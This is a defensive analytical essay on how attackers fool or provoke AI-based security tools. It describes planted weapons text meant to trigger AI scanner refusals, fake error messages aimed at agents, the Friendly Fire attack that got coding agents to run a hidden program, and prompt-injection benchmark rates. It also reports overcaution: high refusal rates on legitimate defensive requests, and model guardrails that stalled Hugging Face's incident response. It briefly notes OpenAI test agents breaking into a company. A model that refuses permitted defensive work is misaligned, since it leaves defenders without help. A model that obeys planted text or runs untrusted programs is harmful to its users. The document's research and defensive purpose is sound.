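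Not every sample comes from a criminal. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Google has also reported it in real attacks, so testers may not be its only users. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) says that Talos traced one such text to a named instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in the wild. Attackers may copy the text without knowing whether it works, since adding it takes little effort, so its spread shows only that they think it is worth trying.

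The evidence of damage is much weaker. The 35% comes from test runs, and neither that figure nor Cloudflare's experiment shows that planted text has let a real intrusion through. Even a successful intrusion would not prove that the text had helped. Cadieux notes that MANTLEMAZE, one of the four Talos families, also switches off security software from deep inside the operating system. It might therefore get past a company's defences even if the text had no effect.

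A broader count suggests that much AI-related malware never reaches a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 samples and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. But the collection in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) includes malware that merely impersonates an AI brand and malware that a language model helped to write, so the count is weak evidence about text aimed at defenders.

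Successful deception would also be hard to count. An analyst may find planted text that failed, and a security company may publish it, but when planted text works, the file is marked harmless and nobody has a reason to open it again. The absence of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that there are none than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a ransom demand. Defenders could learn more by using other means to check a random sample of the files a model had passed.

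## Using the defender's own reactions against it

An attacker who can predict when a model will refuse to read a file, or when a system will lock an account, can trigger that reaction on purpose. This doesn't always require a wrong verdict. The model that refuses to read a file hasn't classified it as harmless, and the system that locks an account after a burst of wrong passwords may be right that someone is guessing them.

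### Refusals

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Commercial models often also have a guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks the model's input and output and replaces the answer with a refusal if either looks dangerous. Some malware now contains text meant to trigger these protections, so that a model asked to scan the file returns a refusal instead of an assessment. If the scanning software treats that refusal as a clean result, the file gets through, even if the model neither obeys nor believes the text.

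The simplest example is a script that UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET found it in August 2026 and named the technique GuardBreaker. A comment in the script asks for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET infers from this content that the comment was meant to make AI tools stop reading the script, but names no product that did. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) attributes the script to UAC-0099 partly because it installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

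In June, the security company Socket had found a similar trick in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malware, known as Hades, stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers, and its main file opened with fake instructions to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. SC Media reports that Hades follows the pattern of earlier malware from a group called TeamPCP. The resemblance is weak evidence of who wrote Hades, because the worm's source code is publicly available, according to Zscaler. Socket, quoted by Schneier, says the text could cause refusals in "weak pipelines" but doesn't get past ordinary detection rules.

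Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a file from a related June campaign aimed at JavaScript developers. He gave it to several models through chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every way he tried it. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code before the guardrail erased its answer.

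Cohen doesn't say how many times he ran each test, and he tested general-purpose models, not finished security products. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one user saw Anthropic's Fable pause on a Hades file, but calls this "by no means scientific". None of these accounts names a security product that let malware through because planted text triggered a refusal.

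*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a different result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when it was asked to untangle deliberately obscured code. Planted text about weapons had no effect, but the model refused in all three attempts when the code was readable and behaved like real malware. With code that contained no malware, it refused all five times when the request described the task as security work and none of the five times when the request left that description out. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a defender's ordinary work can set off a refusal without an attacker trying to cause one.

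*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It used 2,390 real examples from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack. They refused requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Telling models that the user had permission made refusals more common, perhaps because attackers also claim permission.

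In July 2026, AI models' refusals delayed an investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it investigated the intrusion largely with AI of its own. But the first models it tried didn't help because their guardrails blocked requests containing large numbers of real attack commands, The Stack reports. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune (2026), and switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

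The agents don't seem to have planned this. But the incident is better evidence of harm than any of the malware samples, because a company under attack lost the use of its preferred tool. A human attacker could do the same deliberately, by filling a system with material that commercial models refuse to handle and hoping that the victim had no alternative ready.

### False error messages

A model may also stop work because something appears to be wrong with its own session. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that carries 38 false system messages about expired access, a lack of memory or disk space, repeated failures and security problems. The messages imitate the format that an AI triage tool might use for its own notices. SentinelLABS thinks they are meant to make an AI agent abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

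Pandey and Bhujang tested false administrator's notes about the evidence, whereas these messages are about the model reading it. A model can check a claim about a file against the file's code, but to check a claim about its own memory, it needs a report from the surrounding software that an attacker can't forge.

SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, because Apple's built-in malware detector recognises the file under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean attacks. It doesn't report that the messages worked on any AI tool. When it checked in June, none of the conventional engines on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected the file. Those engines don't hold a conversation that a false error message could interrupt, so that result doesn't show whether the trick works.

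### What happens after a refusal

Suppose a company uses a language model to scan new software packages, and 1,000 malicious packages arrive containing text meant to make the model refuse to scan them. The model refuses half and catches 90% of the rest. If the company's software counts a refusal as a pass, 550 malicious packages get through: 500 that the model refused to scan and 50 that it scanned but missed.

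Now suppose the company sends every refusal to an analyst or a different scanner, which also catches 90%. Only 100 packages get through, the same number as if the attackers had planted no text. In general, if the model refuses a share r of malicious files, misses a share m of those it reads, and the second check misses a share s, then

Miss rate if a refusal counts as a pass = r + (1 − r)m

Miss rate if a refusal leads to a second check = rs + (1 − r)m

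The difference between them is r(1 − s), so a second check helps most when refusals are common and the check is good. A second scanner helps little if it is another model with a similar guardrail.

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file elsewhere. Like Cadieux, he also regards planted text as a warning sign. If a company does both, attackers may be worse off planting the text than leaving it out, because legitimate packages rarely begin with a request for weapons.

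Escalation takes time, however. If the company submits 300 suspicious files a day and the model refuses 34.3% of them, as in the student competition, about 103 go to analysts. At ten minutes each, these files take about 17 hours of work a day, before any attacker tries to cause a refusal. ESET points out that attackers might deliberately cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

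### Flooding the analysts

Attackers were overloading security staff long before language models existed. In 2001, two free tools called Stick and Snot automated this. Both used the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, to generate traffic that matched those rules. Snort raised alarms as its rules required, and the people reading the alarms had to find any real attack among them. Snort's developers responded by letting it ignore suspicious packets that didn't belong to an established connection. This removed much of the fake traffic, but it didn't help with the kinds of network traffic that need no connection.

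A flood of false alarms works by using up analysts' attention. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alarm can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the intruder's one real alarm is one of only 48 that day, the analyst will get to it. If the intruder sets off another 4,752 and the analyst picks at random, the chance of checking the real one during that shift falls to 1%. Most alarms tend to be false even on an ordinary day, and a flood raises that share at a time the intruder chooses.

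Grouping similar alarms makes a crude flood of false ones much less effective, and language models are good at grouping them. But overwhelmed staff may switch off the rule that produces the alarms, and the intruder decides which rule that is by choosing which alarms to trigger. An intruder who plans to copy a database at night could spend the two weeks before setting off false alarms about copied databases. A triage assistant that learns from the alarms analysts dismiss could then learn to dismiss real alarms of the same kind, even if nobody switches off the rule.

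An attacker could also use refusals to flood the analysts' queue by publishing thousands of harmless packages containing text that makes models refuse. Each refusal would add a package to the queue. If the company automatically blocked every package with such text to save its analysts' time, anyone who slipped a comment containing it into a competitor's open-source project could get the competitor's software blocked.

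### Getting something harmless blocked

Reuters reported an allegation of this kind in August 2015. Two unnamed former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab said the company had tricked rivals into blocking harmless files. They said staff would take a common, legitimate file, insert malicious code and anonymously submit the altered version to VirusTotal, which shares suspicious files with antivirus companies. Rivals that learned to detect the altered file might then also block the original. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

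Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, called such conduct unethical and said it had been a victim of a similar attack. The allegation remains unproven, but there is better evidence that somebody was carrying out such attacks. A Microsoft research director told Reuters that in 2013 the company's antivirus software quarantined legitimate printer software because it resembled a version into which someone had inserted malicious code. He then found many more such files, but he didn't say who had made them.

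Kaspersky had shown in public that the method could work. In 2010 it labelled ten harmless files as malicious, and as many as 14 other companies then did the same. Kaspersky said it did this to show that rivals were copying its verdicts, and the experiment isn't evidence that it ran the later, secret attacks. Because of the copying, an attacker who fooled one company could cause false alarms at several others, so agreement between scanners was weaker evidence than it looked.

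An attacker can also get a customer blocked without corrupting any training data. Suppose an online wholesaler supplies medicines to pharmacies, and its security system watches for password guessing. An attacker who knows one pharmacy's username keeps entering wrong passwords for it. The system correctly detects an attempted break-in. The harm to the pharmacy depends on what the system is allowed to do next.

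| What the system may do without approval | Effect on the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | None, though the analyst loses ten minutes |
| Ask for a second proof of identity | A short delay at each login |
| Lock the account for 30 minutes | No orders while the attacker keeps going |
| Suspend every account in the pharmacy's chain until someone reviews them | No orders from any branch, perhaps for a whole weekend |

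If five wrong passwords trigger a lock, the attacker can keep the account locked all day with 240 of them. In the last row, five could be enough to close every branch's account. The attacker does no more work than in the first row, and the detector is no less accurate, so the greater damage comes only from the detector's greater authority.

If a provocation triggers the defender's reaction with probability q, and the reaction causes harm h, the expected harm per provocation is q × h. Giving the defender more authority raises h. Improving its detection raises q, because a system that detects password guessing more reliably also reacts more reliably to guessing staged to provoke it. A test that counts misses and false alarms would score each resulting account lock as a success.

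The wholesaler still has a reason to lock accounts, because a thief who guesses the password could order medicines at the pharmacy's expense. It has to compare the thefts a lock prevents with the outages an attacker can cause with it. In this example, asking for a second proof of identity would probably stop most thieves and leave the pharmacy able to order.

### Friendly Fire

An attacker does the most damage by provoking the defender into running the attacker's program. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the rush to adopt AI for defence, published an attack of this kind called Friendly Fire. They tested it on Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both are agents that can read code and run commands on the user's computer.

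The researchers added files to a copy of a real open-source library and asked each agent to test its security. The library's documentation made running one of the new files seem like a normal part of that job. The agent ran it, which started a hidden program that could have contained malware.

The agents were using standard installations in a mode that lets them run commands without asking the user, provided a second AI system judges the commands safe. The Hacker News (2026) notes that users must switch this mode on, and that there were no reports of criminals using the attack. The demonstration also ended once the program had run, and did not include an attempt to take over the rest of the machine.

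Milanov and Khlaaf say the attack succeeded repeatedly but don't give a success rate. They designed it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. Sonnet 5 sometimes detected that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it, but both models still ran the program in those cases.

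The agents wrongly judged the program safe to run, but the attack didn't depend on their final verdict on the library. Even if an agent had then written an excellent report condemning the library, the attacker's program would already have run.

The researchers told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment, according to *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that both companies and Google released mitigations for other flaws in their coding agents that separate researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference.

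The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations shouldn't let AI agents read untrusted material if the agents can run code or reach sensitive systems. It doesn't think human approval solves the problem, because people who have to approve command after command stop checking them properly. It also advises against using such agents for cyber defence at all.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI rejects that last step. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he agrees that a model update won't fix the weakness, but he blames letting one agent read untrusted data, run commands and access sensitive systems. The experiment fits his narrower conclusion better, since every agent in it could run commands. An agent that could only read the library might still have called it safe, but it couldn't have run the attacker's program.

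## Whether stronger models and special training make defenders hard to fool

Stronger models may not make defensive systems hard to fool. It is natural to hope they will, because many of the failures described so far look stupid. A competent analyst wouldn't clear a malicious program because someone had pasted text from a game into it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that people in the field had often assumed the problem would go away as models improved. The essay gives reasons to doubt this, mainly an experiment with the board game Go.

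### A superhuman player that loses to a bad one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent that was trying to win. An attacker has little room for tricks, since a player can only place a stone or pass. So if ability makes any system robust, KataGo should be robust.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. During training, this adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

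Most amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then capturing the ring. Searching further ahead only partly protected KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version that did no searching, and 72% of games against one that examined 10 million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

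This shows that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, even in a contest. But the attacker had a fixed target and unlimited private practice. Someone who buys a copy of an antivirus product has much the same advantages, as the Cylance researchers did. Attacking a bank's fraud detector from outside is much harder.

### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to show a model attacks during training. Ordinary training looks for the model m with the lowest expected loss. Adversarial training looks for the one with the lowest worst-case loss:

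min over m of E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial loss, with N(x) as the set of inputs an attacker could send in place of x. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging version of each input, and the outer minimum represents the developer's search for the model with the lowest loss on those versions. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so developers approximate it by running an attack, and they alternate between attacking the model and training it.

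Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, applied adversarial training to language models trained for tasks such as spotting spam. In each round, they attacked a sample of inputs by adding a short string of text optimised to change the current model's verdict. They added 200 of these altered inputs to a growing pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

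Adversarial training mostly requires extra computing power, because every round has to run the attack again. N(x) can include only changes that somebody has thought of, so a developer can't train against the rest. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a game of "whack-a-mole". Howe's group trained spam detectors against adversarial text added at the end of each input. The larger detectors kept most of their resistance when the text appeared nine-tenths of the way through, but no model of any size reliably did when it appeared at the beginning.

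KataGo's developer also tried adversarial training by adding positions that contained the ring trap to the program's practice games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8% of the computing power spent on the repair, and it won 92% of games. Another new adversary did not use the ring trap and won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

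The researchers also tried repairing KataGo with nine rounds of attack and retraining and, separately, with a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The adversaries won 56% of games against the developer's version, 42% against the nine-round version and 78% against the version with the different network.

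These repairs helped somewhat. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The adversary that won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions needed 26% of the program's training computing power. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training a program to resist any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding the attack. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would help defenders too.

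A security company is in a similar position when someone reports a way past its product. It can probably block that method quickly, but customers learn little from this about whether the product will stop the next method.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Howe and colleagues also measured the effect of model size before any adversarial training. On judging whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Even the smallest spam detector classified 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so testing on old emails would have revealed almost nothing about how vulnerable the models were to attack.

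With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power. At every model size, if the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling theirs. But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. That would be encouraging, but the trend comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now use.

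*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared jailbreaks against models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest model was much better protected against a method that needs a lot of computing power, but nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to one that needs little, which an attacker who can choose will use.

Another option is to give reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, more time to reason. Zaremba and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of their tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. In one of these tests, a model looked up an answer on a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word.

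The improvement was clear only where the task had a clear right answer. When the models had to decide whether a request broke a safety policy, attackers could find wordings on which even people disagreed, and longer reasoning did not always help. More reasoning should help a triage assistant ignore an order hidden in a log entry, because the order is plainly illegitimate. It may help less in deciding whether a 3 a.m. login belongs to a travelling salesperson, where the right answer is much less clear. The web page test also left the facts on the page unchanged, so it measured whether the model would obey planted text, not whether it would believe false information. A model that reasons carefully from forged evidence can still reach the conclusion the attacker wants.

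According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also helps smaller open models when attackers can't see the reasoning, but makes models easier to attack when they can. An intruder can rarely read a triage assistant's reasoning, but an intruder who knows which open model the assistant uses can download a copy and read the copy's reasoning.

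### Prompt injection in 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from prompt injection tests, which show rapid improvement. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for several models on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier results from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards.

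| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. In every row, though, an attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed than one who tries once.

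Repetition also helps attackers less than it would if attempts were independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt on Opus 4.5, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 99%, but the actual figure was 63%. As in the earlier jailbreak data, some targets are probably much harder to fool than others, and a company can't tell from the average how hard its own system is to fool.

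Results also depend heavily on the attacker and the setting. According to VentureBeat, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, but 7.03% succeeded in a coding test that used an adaptive attack tool. Extra safeguards cut the rate in the coding test to 2.09%. Opus 4.6, which did badly with a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

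The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They aren't a random sample, because attackers will design new attacks specifically against Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

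The large gaps between leading models from different companies suggest that how a company trains its model against injection matters more than how capable the model is. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark was 16.5%. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was at 20.8%, so a new generation of model made hardly any difference. On another benchmark, LivePI, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists success rates in May 2026 ranging from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Capability may still help somewhat, since the weaker versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol.

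TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. Defensive systems receive most of their hostile material that way. These benchmarks test only whether a model obeys planted instructions, so even a model with a perfect score might still be misled by a false claim.

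### Guarantees for some kinds of change

Tests show only that particular attacks failed. Two other methods can each rule out a whole class of attacks in advance, though neither class covers everything an attacker might do.

Randomised smoothing comes from research on image classifiers. To classify a picture, the developer makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R can alter the winning answer, where

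R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up on a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

With two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, R is about 1.16 when 99% of noisy copies get the same answer and about 0.64 when only 90% do.

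The certificate guarantees that no change within R, even from an attack nobody has invented yet, will alter the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. Developers have to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because each picture can need thousands of runs. The noise also hides detail the classifier could have used. FAR.AI reports that on a standard set of photographs, DensePure, a leading method at the time, had a certified accuracy of 77.8% against very small changes and 54.6% against changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. The best ordinary classifier was 91.0% accurate on unaltered pictures.

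Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, which is a bigger problem for defensive AI. The Cylance researchers added a lot of text to each file, and a spammer can add 20 words. Noise also makes less sense for programs than for pictures, since random changes usually break a program. As Zaremba and colleagues point out, developers who use smoothing have to choose the noise with likely attacks in mind, so smoothing, like adversarial training, depends partly on guessing the attacks.

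Monotonic classifiers fit malware better. Hoffman describes them as learning only the signs that a file is malicious and ignoring signs that it is harmless. In mathematical terms, if file x′ has at least as much of every feature as file x, then

score(x′) ≥ score(x)

where a higher score means more suspicious. For a detector that adds up weighted evidence, this means that no feature can have a negative weight. Adding harmless content to a malicious file therefore can't make it look safer. This would have stopped the Cylance bypass, and the same rule in a spam filter would stop spammers from padding their messages with innocent words. The guarantee does require features that adding content can't reduce. A count of suspicious commands qualifies, but their share of the file doesn't, because padding lowers it.

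The drawback of a monotonic detector is that it has to disregard good evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a detector gives 3 points for encrypting many files, 2 for deleting old copies and −4 for a feature found almost only in a well-known backup program. The alarm threshold is 4. Ransomware that encrypts files and deletes old copies scores 5 and sets off an alarm, while the backup program does both but has the feature, so it scores 1 and passes. A monotonic detector can't subtract points for the feature, so both score 5. The company has to accept false alarms on the backup program or find another way to tell the two apart.

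Monotonic classifiers can also be fooled by attackers who remove or hide suspicious features, as malware authors already do when they scramble their code. Hoffman says Microsoft's antivirus service uses three monotonic models alongside other defences, which seems sensible because defenders know exactly which trick those models resist. The idea seems harder to apply to a language model, which has to let one sentence change how it interprets the rest.

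### What hardening costs

Each of these methods can make a system worse at its ordinary job. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed why in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a deliberately simple case. A detector has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which attackers can't alter. It also has many weak clues, each only slightly better than a guess, that together are almost always right. An attacker can change every weak clue just enough to make it point the other way.

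Suppose the strong clue is right with probability p and the detector's ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ. When an attacker alters every input, the detector's accuracy can be at most

[ p / (1 − p) ] × δ

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a detector that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. A detector that used only the strong clue would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. To exceed 95% on ordinary inputs, a detector has to follow the weak clues when they contradict the strong one, and an attacker can create that contradiction at will.

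Hoffman applies the trade-off to cyber defence. The maker of a self-driving car might reasonably accept less robustness in return for fewer ordinary crashes if attacks on cars are rare. But a security company's ordinary inputs include attacks, so it has to choose which attacks to miss. His example is a system that looks for malware communicating with its operators. Training it on disguised traffic can make it worse at detecting undisguised traffic.

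Suppose the ordinary version of such a system misses 1% of undisguised attacks and 60% of disguised ones, while the hardened version misses 4% and 20%. The hardened version misses fewer attacks overall once more than about 7% of them are disguised. But the company can't base its choice on today's share alone, because attackers have more reason to disguise their traffic if the company picks the ordinary version. Hoffman also warns that a vendor whose customers mostly face opportunistic criminals may tune its system to them and leave a government customer exposed to a more skilled attacker.

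There is good evidence that the trade-off isn't fixed. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, performance on unaltered data usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. Longer reasoning tends to improve ordinary performance, and on clear-cut tasks it tends to improve robustness too. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues built for their game missed much less of the disguised spam than an ordinary filter did and raised fewer false alarms.

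In the simple case, the bound depends on p, so defenders can have both high accuracy and high robustness if they find a clue that is right 99.9% of the time and that attackers can't alter. Ransomware's need to encrypt files is roughly this kind of clue, although backup programs keep it from being perfect. But the trade-off doesn't explain every failure. Tseng and colleagues' repairs failed in Go, even though they note that the game has no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attack.

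### Forecasts and the record so far

FAR.AI's essay gave a 20% chance that people would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always cheat a system out of a little money.

These numbers are openly subjective, but the reasons behind them are useful. Progress before transformative AI could come from a new insight or from steady improvement. After transformative AI arrives, far more money would depend on solving the problem, and AI could do some of the research. The essay compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades until modern ciphers gave codemakers the advantage. The case for "never" is that better machine learning also helps attackers.

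The security researcher Nicholas Carlini was more pessimistic in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers. He said his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on the small problem of stopping tiny changes to a picture from fooling a classifier. The best results had improved steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off. To illustrate the field's standards, he changed one character in the test code of a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

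He thought language models might be easier to defend, because an attacker can change text in fewer ways than a picture. But he expected defences for them to be harder to check. He could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

Later results support both halves of that view. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that filters placed around an Anthropic model cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. In a public trial, four participants got past all eight levels of protection after five days. The article also describes a contest run by Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded against 23 of 25 models. The other two were Gray Swan's own, and used a technique that interrupts a model when its internal activity resembles the start of a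 harmful answer. A Gray Swan co-founder co-wrote the article, and the director of the centre that funds the publication co-wrote the paper that introduced the technique, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

The gains since then, up to Opus 5, are larger than most listeners would have expected from Carlini's talk. They don't contradict his main example, the image problem, because there the attacker can see the whole model, whereas an attacker who reaches Opus 5 only through Anthropic's service can't. The gap between Opus 4.8's 0.5% and 7.03% also supports his worry about checking, because buyers would have judged the model very differently depending on which figure they saw.

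The new results are some evidence that steady improvement can work, but they are still far from meeting the definition of "solved" in FAR.AI's forecast. A 2% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts would be excellent for a mail filter but far too high for a system where one success could be catastrophic.

Carlini advised his audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. The maker of a malware detector can't entirely follow this advice, because attackers write the files the detector scans. But the company that installs the detector can still decide how much depends on its verdict.

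## Designing the system to withstand a fooled model

A company can be well protected even if attackers sometimes fool its malware detector, as long as little depends on any one verdict. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies can manage attacks more cheaply by changing the design around a model than by making the model itself robust.

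### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that attackers have altered to fool the model. The comparison assumes that every altered input fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on altered inputs only as often as on others. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

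z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. It also costs more to train, easily needing 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. If the robust model is 94.5% accurate, it would still prevent 4,500 errors per million inputs. An extra training cost of $450,000 would then pay for itself over those million inputs only if the average error cost more than $100.

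The assumption that all errors cost the same does a lot of work here, and Raff and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model is worth having if its accuracy is at least about 86%, not counting the cost of training.

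Companies rarely know p, so Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's verdicts. If staff check 300 inputs and find no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). This estimate covers only attacks that staff can recognise.

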